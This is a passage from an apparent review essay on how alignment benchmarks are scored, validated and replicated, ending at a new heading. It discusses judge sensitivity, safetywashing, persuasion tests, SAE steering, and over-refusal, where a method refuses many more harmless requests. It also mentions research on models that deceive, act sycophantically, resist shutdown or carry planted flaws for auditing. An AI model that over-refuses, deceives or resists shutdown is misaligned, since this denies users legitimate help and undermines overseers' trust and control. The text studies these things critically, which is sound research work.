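Published papers use all of these approaches. *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026), which proposes an alignment method, reports a refusal rate based on key phrases and a judge's average harm score on a scale of 1 to 5. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) rejects phrase matching because it misses soft refusals, partial help and answers that open with a safety warning and then comply. In OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), human reviewers rated the safety of each answer from 0 to 3 and ranked the answers by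 helpfulness.

Changing the judge can sharply change a score. In a pilot experiment for *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), a second judge raised the share of answers counted as unsafe from 6.4% to 17.4%. The judges mostly agreed about the worst answers. For one model, the second judge flagged 147 of the 152 answers that the first had flagged, plus 266 others, apparently because it needed less practical detail to call an answer unsafe. The effect being studied, that of rewording the requests, changed far less, from 11.5 to 9.9 percentage points.

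Rankings also change fairly little when the judge's instructions are reworded. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) ranked six models under 12 versions of the instructions. On average, switching from one version to another changed the order of fewer than one of the 15 possible pairs of models. The safest and least safe models kept their places, and most swaps happened in the middle of the ranking.

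Custom metrics distort comparisons between papers more than comparisons within a paper. A reader who compares a score of 6.4% in one paper with 17.4% in another may see a large difference in safety when only the judges differ. Within a paper, the same judge scores both models, and a large difference between them will usually remain if the judge is changed. Small differences are less likely to remain, and preference optimization papers often report gains of only a few points.

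### Why researchers build their own tests

The person who writes the first test for a new kind of failure is often the one who noticed the failure and is now trying to fix it. In Röttger and colleagues' review, datasets that each cover one specific safety problem first appeared in 2022. Later examples include a test of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. Under a ban on self-built benchmarks, researchers working on such problems would have had to either wait for outsiders to write a test or report scores on tests of something else.

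Older tests also go out of date. ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts, two of the five safety datasets used most often in model releases, consist of unfinished texts for a model to complete, which is not how people use chatbots. Published test items can enter the training data of later models. Li, Tang and colleagues note that the forms and targets of hate speech shift over time, so even the right answers can change.

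Other tests become too easy. Ott and colleagues examined 1,079 records of best scores over time. In 378 of them, scores came close to their final level early and then hardly moved. Suppose a baseline already passes 98% of a test with 500 prompts. A method that halves the remaining failures changes only five answers. If each change were equally likely to be for better or worse, all five would go the same way about 6% of the time. The improvement could be important in a product with millions of users, but this test could barely distinguish it from chance.

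Researchers can also optimize too much for shared tests. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, lists this as a common criticism of benchmarks, although studies of image and text classification have mostly found little overfitting. A variety of tests offers some protection, because a quirk in one team's items is unlikely to recur in another's, but only if researchers run each method on several tests rather than just their own.

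### The debate over a shared measure of progress

In August 2025, researchers on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion, debated whether alignment auditing, which means investigating a model for worrying behaviour or goals, should adopt a shared measure of progress. The debate began with *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (Marks, 2025). Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, compared auditing with areas such as reinforcement learning algorithms, where researchers agree on a measure and treat a higher score as likely progress. Without such a measure, Marks argued, newcomers don't know what to work on, nobody can tell which approaches are succeeding, and the field follows the opinions of a few prominent people.

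Marks proposed measuring the success rate of auditing agents, which are AI agents that try to find a flaw researchers have deliberately planted in a model. To evaluate a new tool, such as a search engine for the model's training data, researchers would give it to the agent and measure how much more often the agent finds the flaw. Marks pointed to a group of techniques that disturb a model's internal activity to bring out behaviour that normally stays hidden. Their inventors had each evaluated them quantitatively on a different custom-built test, which made the techniques hard to compare, whereas the same agent could try them all.

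Richard Ngo, another participant, called a "numbers-go-up science" a contradiction in terms. Ngo argued that great science produces new concepts that nobody can compare numerically with the old ones. The bigger the advance, the harder it is to specify beforehand which problems it should solve, and Ngo doubted that anyone could have done this for Darwin's theory of evolution. Bad metrics are worse than none because they mislead people. Ngo wanted junior researchers to concentrate on understanding misalignment instead of optimizing somebody else's proxy.

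Marks agreed that bad metrics are worse than none, and denied having asked researchers in general to introduce more metrics. Marks had proposed one specific measure and thought critics should explain what was wrong with it. Marks also in effect defended self-built tests, arguing that solving a problem nobody else can solve is good evidence of a real insight, even if the researcher constructs the problem after having the insight. A footnote to the original post calls custom-built evaluations "good and reasonable things to do", though less convincing than success on a common test.

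Two other commenters did examine the measure itself. Ryan Greenblatt worried that the planted flaws would differ too much from the most dangerous kinds of misalignment. Current models are bad at concealing their aims, so probing their behaviour may work better on them than on the systems that worry Greenblatt most. Fabien Roger expected most techniques to find a given flaw either almost always or almost never, with success varying widely between flaws. Raising the detection rate for one flaw from 50% to 60% would then matter less than finding a flaw that no existing technique can detect.

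Marks's team also had only one high-quality test model for open-ended audits, so it used that model both to develop its agents and to measure their success. Marks called this "a massive no-no" and estimated that the model had taken 8 to 12 months of full-time work to build. AuditBench, one of the benchmarks that Solanke discusses, tests audits across a range of hidden behaviours and tools. Success on it depends partly on how the target model was trained, and a tool that works well on its own may help an agent less. This supports Roger's suspicion that a single average will not show which technique is best.

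Ngo's objection is most persuasive for research that is still looking for the right concepts. It is weaker against papers that report a score and claim to beat a rival, such as preference optimization papers, because they already rely on a metric. A common test would not require them to measure anything they don't already try to measure, though it could still be a bad test.

### When a new benchmark is justified

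A new benchmark makes sense when existing ones can't detect the difference that matters, because none covers the failure, scores are already near the ceiling, or the test items have leaked. Researchers can show this by running the closest existing test and publishing the result. If an established sycophancy test already separates a new chatbot from its baseline, researchers need some other reason to build a second one.

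Scores on the older test are useful even when the new one is clearly needed. If a method gains 25 points on its developers' benchmark and nothing elsewhere, it may have fixed a problem that other tests miss, or it may only suit the new items. Readers can't tell which from the older scores, but they can see that the question exists. Developers should also set some items aside before they start tuning, which Marks's team could not do with a single test model.

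The benchmark needs an exact description of its scoring rule. Solanke recommends a standard record for every metric, covering the judge, how individual scores combine into a total, and any departure from the usual definition. Yu and colleagues also recommend reporting the judge's version and full instructions, which risks the benchmark leaves out, and whose values define harm. Publishing the models' answers would help too, since anyone who had the 200 answers in the example with models A and B could apply all three rules in an afternoon.

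Developers should also check what a useless system would score. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark for how much the wording of instructions affects LLM judges, reports a flaw in its own design. The wording varied with the correct answer, so a judge that always gave the same verdict would have seemed to strongly prefer certain wordings. *JudgeSense* now recommends reporting "what nothing scores" before any model's results. On a refusal test, a program that refuses every prompt would get 100%. NESSiE, another benchmark in Solanke's catalogue, prevents this by giving credit only when a model withholds information in one case and provides it in a matching case where the user is entitled to it.

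Finally, somebody has to maintain the benchmark or retire it. Solanke classed the code repositories of 137 of the 195 benchmarks as stale, and Li, Tang and colleagues note that the field has no established rules for retiring a benchmark. Developers could set their own rules when they publish, for example by announcing they will replace the items once several models pass 95% of them.

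## Do alignment benchmarks measure what their names say?

A benchmark can have a clear scoring rule, many users and fresh test items and still measure the wrong thing. If a test of honesty consists of hard factual questions, a model can raise its score by learning more facts without becoming more honest. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality in its name. Researchers can't measure honesty directly, so they check a test of it by comparing its results with those of other tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces the two usual checks to a 1955 paper by psychologists Cronbach and Meehl. The convergent check is whether tests of the same quality rank models similarly, and the discriminant check is whether the rankings from tests of different qualities are less similar.

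### Comparing tests by how they rank models

Studies of AI benchmarks usually measure agreement with Spearman's rank correlation. Researchers rank $n$ models on both tests and take the difference $d$ between each model's two ranks. If there are no ties, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

It is 1 if both tests put the models in the same order, about 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. In this invented example, five models take two honesty tests and a general knowledge exam:

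| Model | Rank on honesty test 1 | Rank on honesty test 2 | Rank on the exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 4 |

The honesty tests correlate with each other at 0.8, so they pass the convergent check. But test 1 correlates with the exam at 0.9, so it fails the discriminant check and may mostly measure knowledge.

Five models are too few to establish how two benchmarks are correlated. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared safety benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Across seven models, scores for recognizing harmless behaviour in other agents' records had a correlation of −0.64 with scores for avoiding harmful tasks, which looked like a trade-off. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02.

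### Which safety benchmarks follow general capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, applied the discriminant check to safety benchmarks on a large scale. To give each model a single score for general capability, they first collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and rescaled each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varies most between models. This capability score accounted for 71% of the variance in the benchmark scores. It was −7.56 for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters and 4.58 for Llama-3 70B.

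Finally, they turned every safety score round where necessary, so that higher always meant safer, and calculated its rank correlation with the capability score.

| Benchmark | What a model does to score well | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognizes what people consider wrong | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
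| MT-Bench | Gives answers that an LLM judge rates highly | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Gives answers that visitors prefer | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids stereotypes | 0.29 |
| GCG attacks | Resists automatically generated jailbreaks | −0.28 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids unethical acts in text-based games | −0.53 |
| Sycophancy | Does not repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
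| WMDP (biology) | Fails questions on dangerous biology | −0.88 |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so a safety benchmark that correlates this strongly with capability is no more distinct from it than one capability benchmark is from another. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.40 as low and concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely tied to capability. Two of these, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, measure how much people or LLM judges like a model's answers, which preference optimization also trains for.

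ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise that an act is wrong, while MACHIAVELLI tests whether it commits such acts in a game. More capable models score higher on ETHICS but lower on MACHIAVELLI. Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on tests of moral knowledge may generally follow capability more than scores on tests of behaviour do, but they warn against assuming this without measuring it. A later behavioural test, *PropensityBench* (2025), fits this pattern. It measures agents' tendency to take dangerous actions in areas such as cybersecurity, and it found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a model's Chatbot Arena rating.

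A low correlation with general capability does not show that a test is valid, since scores assigned by coin toss would also have a correlation near zero. A strongly negative correlation can still mean that a test measures knowledge. WMDP, for example, is an exam on dangerous subjects with the scoring reversed, so capable models do badly. This scoring suits its purpose of checking whether developers have removed such knowledge from a model.

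### How the metric changes what a test measures

Ren and colleagues also found that two metrics for calibration can behave very differently. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. One common metric, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lower score is better.

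The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration, so an overconfident model can score better than a perfectly calibrated one. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.24 (lower is better). A model that is right 90% of the time but always states 99% is overconfident, yet it scores 0.098. Across real chat models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between accuracy and performance on the Brier score, but only 0.20 for a metric that isolates calibration error. They accept using the Brier score to compare calibration methods on a single model, but object to using it to compare different models.

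Wang and colleagues found a similar problem in R-Judge, which asks a model to label records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. Its main metric, F1, gives no direct credit for recognizing a safe record. About 53% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models they tested. The choice of metric also affects how strongly results correlate with capability. F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, the set of exam questions, while the share of safe records a model recognized had a correlation of only 0.16.

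### When a better model passes for a safer method

Suppose scores on a truthfulness test rise by 4 points for each unit of capability. A team applies its new honesty training to a recent model and compares the result with an older model that is 1.5 units less capable. Even if the training does nothing, the new model will score about 6 points higher. Ren and colleagues call presenting such a gain as safety progress "safetywashing". It can be unintentional, since they think research often counts as safety work simply because a safety team did it.

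Preference optimization papers mostly avoid this version of the problem by applying every method to the same starting model. But training can change a model's capability. If the preferred answers in the training pairs contain better mathematics, a method that learns more from them may raise the model's MT-Bench score by improving its mathematics. A correlation across 26 models can't show whether this happened in a particular experiment. Researchers would have to test each model's capability before and after training.

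One objection to this approach is that a quality can matter for safety and still rise with capability. A chatbot that states the wrong dose of a drug is dangerous whether it is ignorant or dishonest, and a more capable model will probably make fewer such mistakes. Ren and colleagues largely accept this. They argue that companies will improve such qualities anyway as they build more capable models, so safety researchers should work on problems that would otherwise remain. This is a reasonable argument about where to spend effort, and it makes a higher TruthfulQA score poor evidence that somebody has found a way to make models more honest. TruthfulQA can still be a good test of whether models repeat misconceptions.

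A reader of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the paper on the forum LessWrong, raised another objection. Newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, so capability and safety could rise together even if capability contributed nothing to safety. Developers could also lower a benchmark's correlation with capability by choosing which models to include. Co-author adamk agreed that the correlations do not show causation and depend on the models tested, but defended them as a practical starting point.

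### Safety benchmarks that share a concept but disagree

Ren and colleagues compared safety benchmarks with capability but didn't systematically check whether tests of the same safety quality agree. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) did both in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capability and 39 for safety. They gave each benchmark one of 11 labels, such as reasoning, refusal or bias, based mainly on its creators' description. They dropped four benchmarks that hardly separated the models and four on which scores depended too much on the format of the answer, and calculated the rank correlation between every pair of the remaining 48.

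Capability benchmarks mostly agreed with others under the same label, but they often agreed just as well with those under different labels. A reasoning test and a knowledge test may therefore measure much the same thing. Among safety benchmarks, correlations between two tests of refusal, two tests of bias or two tests of detecting unsafe content were often close to zero or negative. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability benchmarks than to others under their own label. The main results were similar for models released before and after October 2024.

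Desai and colleagues also tried to predict which items a model would get right. For each pair of benchmarks, they compared predictions based on one ability score per model with predictions based on a separate score for each benchmark. If both benchmarks measure the same ability, separate scores should hardly improve the predictions. They measured accuracy as AUC, the probability that the prediction is higher for a randomly chosen correct answer than for an incorrect one. Among benchmarks with the same label, separate scores raised AUC by 0.012 for capability benchmarks and by 0.032 for safety benchmarks. Both improvements are small, but the one for safety benchmarks is almost three times as large.

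The way a benchmark collects and scores answers can matter more than its subject. Desai and colleagues found that, for reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests, a shared format predicted agreement between two tests about twice as strongly as a shared label. When they classified format only by whether a test used an LLM judge, a shared label no longer predicted agreement. However, nearly all the refusal tests used an LLM judge and the reasoning tests did not, so the effects of format and label are hard to separate.

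BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, is the clearest example of a misleading label. One item mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy had an average correlation with reasoning benchmarks 0.15 higher than with other bias benchmarks. The accuracy score also includes items in which the text does give the answer, which BBQ's creators included only for comparison. Ren and colleagues had already found a correlation of 0.77 between scores on those items and capability. Companies nevertheless often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias.

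Safety tests may disagree even when each is well made. Desai and colleagues compare safety concepts to the Apgar score for newborn babies, which adds up five signs that need not go together. Refusing a request for a weapon and refusing to insult someone may also be separate abilities. If so, a test of either one can be valid, but a paper that uses only that test can't claim to have improved refusal in general.

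Tests of persuasion disagree partly because their scores mix a model's ability to persuade with its willingness to try. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) ran nine published tests of persuasiveness on the same 15 models. Seven different models came first on at least one test, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. The average correlation was only 0.25 among the eight tests that gave reliable rankings. Some models refused to manipulate anyone and scored zero on those attempts, which lowered agreement between the tests by about a quarter. A developer could therefore make a model look less persuasive by training it to refuse, even if it could still persuade people just as well whenever it agreed to try.

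### What benchmark papers leave undefined and untested

Many of these problems begin when researchers design a test. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 8% of the benchmarks dealt with alignment.

Of the 445 papers, 78% defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but 48% of those definitions were contested, so only about 41% of all the papers gave a widely accepted definition. Harmlessness, for example, has no definition that most researchers accept. Just over half of the papers (53%) offered any evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 35% compared it with other benchmarks of similar qualities, which the convergent check requires. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Readers of the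 other 84% cannot directly tell whether a difference between two models is larger than chance would produce.

The percentages are approximate because the reviewers did not always agree. When two reviewers read the same paper, their agreement was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at these conferences.

Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark developers define the quality they want to measure, state what the definition leaves out, test separately for other skills the task requires, and explain why the task and metric suit the definition. For instance, if a bias test requires careful reading, developers should also measure how well each model reads.

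### Evidence for deception and other human-like misbehaviour

Validity is especially hard to establish when a test's name describes a human motive. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that claims in research on deception, sycophancy, resistance to shutdown and similar behaviour in models often go beyond the evidence. Gupta and colleagues also found that four of the nine safety benchmarks in the data from Bean and colleagues' review had no definition of what they tested.

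In one experiment, Gupta and colleagues studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples begins to misbehave in unrelated areas. They re-scored the same answers with different judge models and slightly different cut-offs, and the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also trained Llama 3.1 8B on harmless statements of unpopular aesthetic tastes, after which 5.9% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. A 6% rate after training on harmful examples may therefore reflect the effect of unusual training data in general.

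Gupta and colleagues in effect ran a discriminant check on two deception probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity to detect deception. They gave the probes individual texts with no intent to deceive, including open sarcasm and cases where the model only translated somebody else's lie. The probes often flagged these texts as deceptive, so they may have learned to detect false or suspicious wording.

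They want researchers to say which of three kinds of evidence supports a claim. For deception, behavioural evidence would show how often a model makes false statements in a given test. Functional evidence would show that people who use the model end up with false beliefs. Causal evidence would identify why the model makes false statements, for example by showing that changing one internal component stops them but leaves the model's other abilities intact. A study can provide one kind without the others, but a claim that a model intends to deceive needs causal evidence.

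Gupta and colleagues add 12 recommendations for particular stages of research. Among other things, researchers should:

- define the behaviour in measurable terms and say what the definition excludes
- check LLM judges against human ratings
- report general capability after any change to a model
- test simpler explanations, such as role-play or confusion about instructions.

Critics could reply that waiting for strong evidence is dangerous when the possible harm is catastrophic. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that calls for more evidence delayed the regulation of tobacco and fossil fuels. They agree that behavioural evidence can justify monitoring and further investigation, but don't want researchers to describe uncertain findings as settled. Their case rests mostly on selected examples, so it shows that these errors occur in prominent work but not how common they are. The same standards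 apply to claims of improvement. If a deception test mostly detects role-play, a method that halves the score may only have made the model worse at role-play.

### Gains that replicate without improving alignment

Outsiders who repeat an experiment learn whether the score rises again, but not what the score means. Suppose a training method raises a model's refusal rate on harmful requests from 70% to 90%. Other teams use new seeds, tune the baseline as much as the new method and write fresh harmful requests. They all find the same 20-point gain, so the original paper reported its result correctly.

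The method may have achieved this by teaching the model to refuse almost anything that mentions drugs or weapons. Suppose refusals of harmless requests rise from 2% to 7%, and 10 of every 1,000 requests in ordinary use are harmful. Out of every 1,000 requests, the model would then stop two more harmful ones and turn away about 50 more legitimate ones, including some from nurses asking about safe doses. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm answering the two harmful requests would have done, which the refusal test does not measure.

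Desai and colleagues found that models with high scores on refusal benchmarks tended to do badly on benchmarks for over-refusal, which means rejecting harmless requests. When a paper reports both scores, readers can see whether a method has made the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones or just more likely to refuse. Most other qualities in alignment, including honesty, don't yet have such a well-matched pair of tests.

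## How much do reported gains shrink when others run the test?

A published gain can survive a re-test, vanish or turn into a loss. The scores alone may not show which of these has happened, because a new test can lower every model's score and leave the gaps between models intact. Shrinkage therefore has to compare gains:

$$\text{shrinkage} = 1 - \frac{\text{gain in the re-test}}{\text{reported gain}}$$

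Suppose a paper reports a score of 60 for the baseline and 70 for the new method. Outsiders who repeat the comparison might get any of these results:

| Result of the re-test | Baseline | New method | Gain | Shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores fall but the ranking holds | 50 | 60 | 10 | 0% |
| The gain vanishes | 70 | 70 | 0 | 100% |
| The ranking reverses | 73 | 70 | −3 | 130% |

When the gain vanishes or reverses in this example, the new method still scores the 70 points its developers reported, but the baseline scores higher, for instance because the outsiders tuned it properly.

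### New images and better-tuned baselines

Image classification is the clearest case in which scores fell on a new test but the reported gains did not shrink. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built the new versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet mentioned earlier, after researchers had used the originals intensively for almost ten years. They took 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet from the original sources and followed the original labelling instructions. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet.

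The order of the models hardly changed. AlexNet, an early neural network, scored 56.5% on the old ImageNet test and 44.0% on the new one. The best model on the old test scored 82.9% and 72.2%. Its lead over AlexNet therefore grew from 26.4 to 28.2 points, a shrinkage of −7%. Across all the ImageNet models, a simple formula predicted the new accuracy well:

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2$$

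Each point gained on the old test corresponded to slightly more than one point on the new test. If years of tuning had merely fitted the models to the old images, later models should have lost more accuracy on the new test than earlier ones. Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. They could recover the old ImageNet scores almost exactly by using only the easiest images they had collected.

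Recht and colleagues tested existing models without retuning them, so their experiment could not reveal a badly tuned baseline. Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017), in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, retuned seven versions of the generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of one network that makes images and another that tries to tell them from real ones. They tried 100 random combinations of settings for each version on each of four image datasets, then retrained with the best combination 50 times, using different seeds. They measured quality by the statistical distance between generated and real images, so a lower score is better.

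With enough tuning, most versions reached similar scores, and a weak version could beat a strong one if it was tuned much more. The results also depended heavily on the dataset. On faces, the newer WGAN GP scored 30.0 (lower is better), far ahead of the 55.0 scored by the non-saturating GAN from the original GAN paper. On handwritten digits, WGAN GP was the worst of the seven versions, scoring 20.3 against the non-saturating GAN's 6.8. Lucic and colleagues found no evidence that any version consistently outperformed the original.

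Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together, which is useful for image search. It is closer to preference optimization, because many of its papers propose a new loss function and compare it with an older one. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) found that many papers claimed improvements of more than 100% over the contrastive loss, a method from 2006.

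Some of these comparisons also used different underlying networks. One widely cited paper used ResNet50, while its rivals had used GoogleNet. Before any metric learning, the top search result on a dataset of bird photographs was a match 48.7% of the time with ResNet50 and 41.1% with GoogleNet. Other papers copied weak baseline scores that seem to come from a 2016 paper, whose implementation used only a small part of the information in each batch of images. Most papers also chose their settings using the test set.

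Musgrave and colleagues trained 14 methods on the same network, ran 50 rounds of automated tuning for each and averaged ten final training runs. On the bird photographs, the contrastive loss came first with 68.1%. The best newer method beat it by 3.7 points on car photographs and 3.1 points on product photographs, both relative improvements of less than 5%. In both cases, the best method was a loss function from face recognition that metric learning papers had left out of their comparisons.

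### Seeds and settings in tests of mathematical reasoning

Language model researchers have made similar mistakes with mathematics tests. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) examined tests such as AIME 2024, which has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points. Rerunning the same trained models with different random seeds for choosing words produced scores with a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points. Moving a model to different computers changed its score by up to 8 points.

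They then re-tested published models with the same software, suitable settings for each model and ten seeds for the smallest tests. Their main baseline was R1-Distill, a small model that DeepSeek had trained on answers from a larger one. The Open-RS developers had made three models by applying reinforcement learning to R1-Distill, and reported gains of 10 to 15% on several tests. In the re-test, R1-Distill scored 28.7% on AIME 2024, and the three Open-RS models scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%.

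The largest of these gains is 2.6 points. Its standard error, based on how much both models varied between seeds, is about 2.9 points, so chance could easily explain it. Another model built on R1-Distill, DeepScaleR, scored 37.0%. Its gain of 8.3 points is more than three standard errors, and it also gained 8.0 points on AIME 2025. These standard errors cover only the randomness in the models' answers, so another set of 30 questions could give a different result.

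Other gains also survived retesting. Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions raised a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model from 12.3% to 30.5% on AIME 2024, and from 7.3% to 26.0% on AIME 2025. Reinforcement learning also produced large gains in models without such fine-tuning, but the size of these gains depended on the baseline. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, a method called Oat-Zero raised one such model from 64.3% to 79.4%, but the version that the model's own developers had trained to follow instructions scored 82.9%.

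The ranking can also reverse from one test to another. OpenThinker2 scored 53.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 30.5% for its predecessor, OpenThinker. On Minerva, another mathematics test, OpenThinker2 scored 33.9% and OpenThinker 37.9%. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that OpenThinker2 did worse on tests that its developers left out of their announcement. They suspect that the developers selected training data that suited the tests in the announcement.

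### Steering models with sparse autoencoders

In alignment research, the most thoroughly re-tested methods outside preference optimization include those for steering, which means pushing a model towards a topic or behaviour while it writes. The simplest way is to ask for it in the prompt. Researchers can also change the model's activations, the numbers it computes between reading a prompt and producing a word. A common technique adds a vector $w$, which represents the concept, to the activations $h$ at one layer:

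$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha w$$

The steering strength α sets how strongly the vector changes the model's activations. Such vectors can come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the activations from a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The autoencoder learns its features without labels, and researchers usually have a language model label them afterwards.

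Early demonstrations suggested that these features could control what a model writes, but tests of steering covered few methods and seldom included ordinary alternatives. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared autoencoders with prompting, with fine-tuning, and with other ways of changing activations. It tested two layers in each of two Gemma models from Google, using 500 concepts per layer from an existing list of feature labels.

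For each concept, a model answered ten everyday instructions while a method tried to work the concept into the answers. An LLM judge gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept ($c$), following the instruction ($i$) and being fluent ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5, while one with a zero on any of the three scores 0. This prevents a method from winning by repeating "Golden Gate Bridge" until the text becomes meaningless. Wu and colleagues picked the steering strength on half the instructions and measured the score on the other half.

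Prompting averaged 0.894, and LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights, averaged 0.615. DiffMean, which uses a vector made by subtracting the average activations for texts without the concept from those for texts with it, scored 0.239. Sparse autoencoders averaged 0.165, although they were expected to outperform several simpler methods.

Wu and colleagues also introduced their own steering method, ReFT-r1, which learns a vector from examples. It averaged 0.543, the highest score among the methods they classed as representation steering. AxBench was therefore an independent evaluation of sparse autoencoders but a self-built benchmark for ReFT-r1. Their finding that ReFT-r1 still fell well short of prompting is more convincing than its lead over its rivals, because they had no obvious reason to want their own method to lose.

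### Replies from researchers who use autoencoders

Wu and colleagues acknowledged that poor feature labels explained part of the autoencoders' low score. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, argued that the choice of features was also at fault. Some features become active when a concept appears in the text but do little to make the model write about it. They therefore measured how strongly each feature changes the model's next word, and kept only features with a large effect. On the larger Gemma model, they obtained these scores:

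| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, as reported in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoder, re-run without selecting features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Autoencoder, re-run with selected features | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, as reported in AxBench | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting, as reported in AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

At layer 31, about three quarters of the improvement over AxBench appeared before Arad and colleagues selected any features. They suggest this was because their sample had different instructions or because the LLM judge was unstable. Either could also have raised the scores of ReFT-r1 and prompting, which they did not rerun. Selecting features also removes the concepts attached to weak features, while the ReFT-r1 average covers all 500 concepts. The autoencoder's apparent lead at layer 31 is therefore weak evidence that it outperforms ReFT-r1, although the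 higher scores after selection support their main point about features.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) call their paper, *Steering LLMs?*, a partial rebuttal of AxBench. They replaced the automatic labels with tags that people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, and kept the 50 best matches between features and tags. With labels from several of the site's forums, autoencoders came close to the LoRA score from AxBench but still did not match prompting. They also found that the judge gave some answers no points for the right concept even though the answers clearly contained it.

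They had good reason to choose concepts that the autoencoder represents well, since they wanted to know whether its features affect the model as their labels suggest. But a user who wants to steer a model towards an arbitrary concept can't limit themselves to those concepts. Selecting the right features is also an unsolved problem. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that picking the features with the highest statistical scores still fails to find the best ones for steering.

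Jørgensen and Hansen also object, fairly, that prompting has an advantage as a baseline because developers have trained chat models to follow prompts. This objection does not matter to a company that wants to control a chatbot, since prompting is available and cheap. But a researcher who wants to know what a feature does can find an autoencoder useful even if it steers less well than a prompt.

In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), several of whom had built AxBench, proposed a better steering method, RePS, and tested it on AxBench. They trained RePS with a preference optimization objective based on SimPO. It substantially narrowed the gap with prompting but didn't close it. When used to suppress a concept, RePS also withstood bypass attempts that defeated prompting.

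*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) then reported a broader re-test of 23 methods on two Gemma models. It measured steering success as well as damage to fluency, knowledge, mathematics, truthfulness and other qualities. Some methods that change activations had beaten prompting on earlier benchmarks, but here none of them expressed the target concept more strongly than prompting without causing more side effects overall.

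One of these methods, A-PSR, raised the score for expressing the concept by 1.30 points on a scale from 0 to 2, while the other qualities worsened by 0.12 on average after rescaling. Whether the gain is worth the loss depends on the use, and Yang and colleagues note that users can adjust the strength to steer very strongly when they want to. They also took their test concepts from the same source as AxBench, so their test shares any bias in that list.

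After these replies, the original verdict on autoencoders looks too harsh, but its main comparison still holds. With better features and labels, autoencoders performed nearly as well as some kinds of fine-tuning, but prompting remained the best overall choice in these tests.

### Knowledge that remains after unlearning

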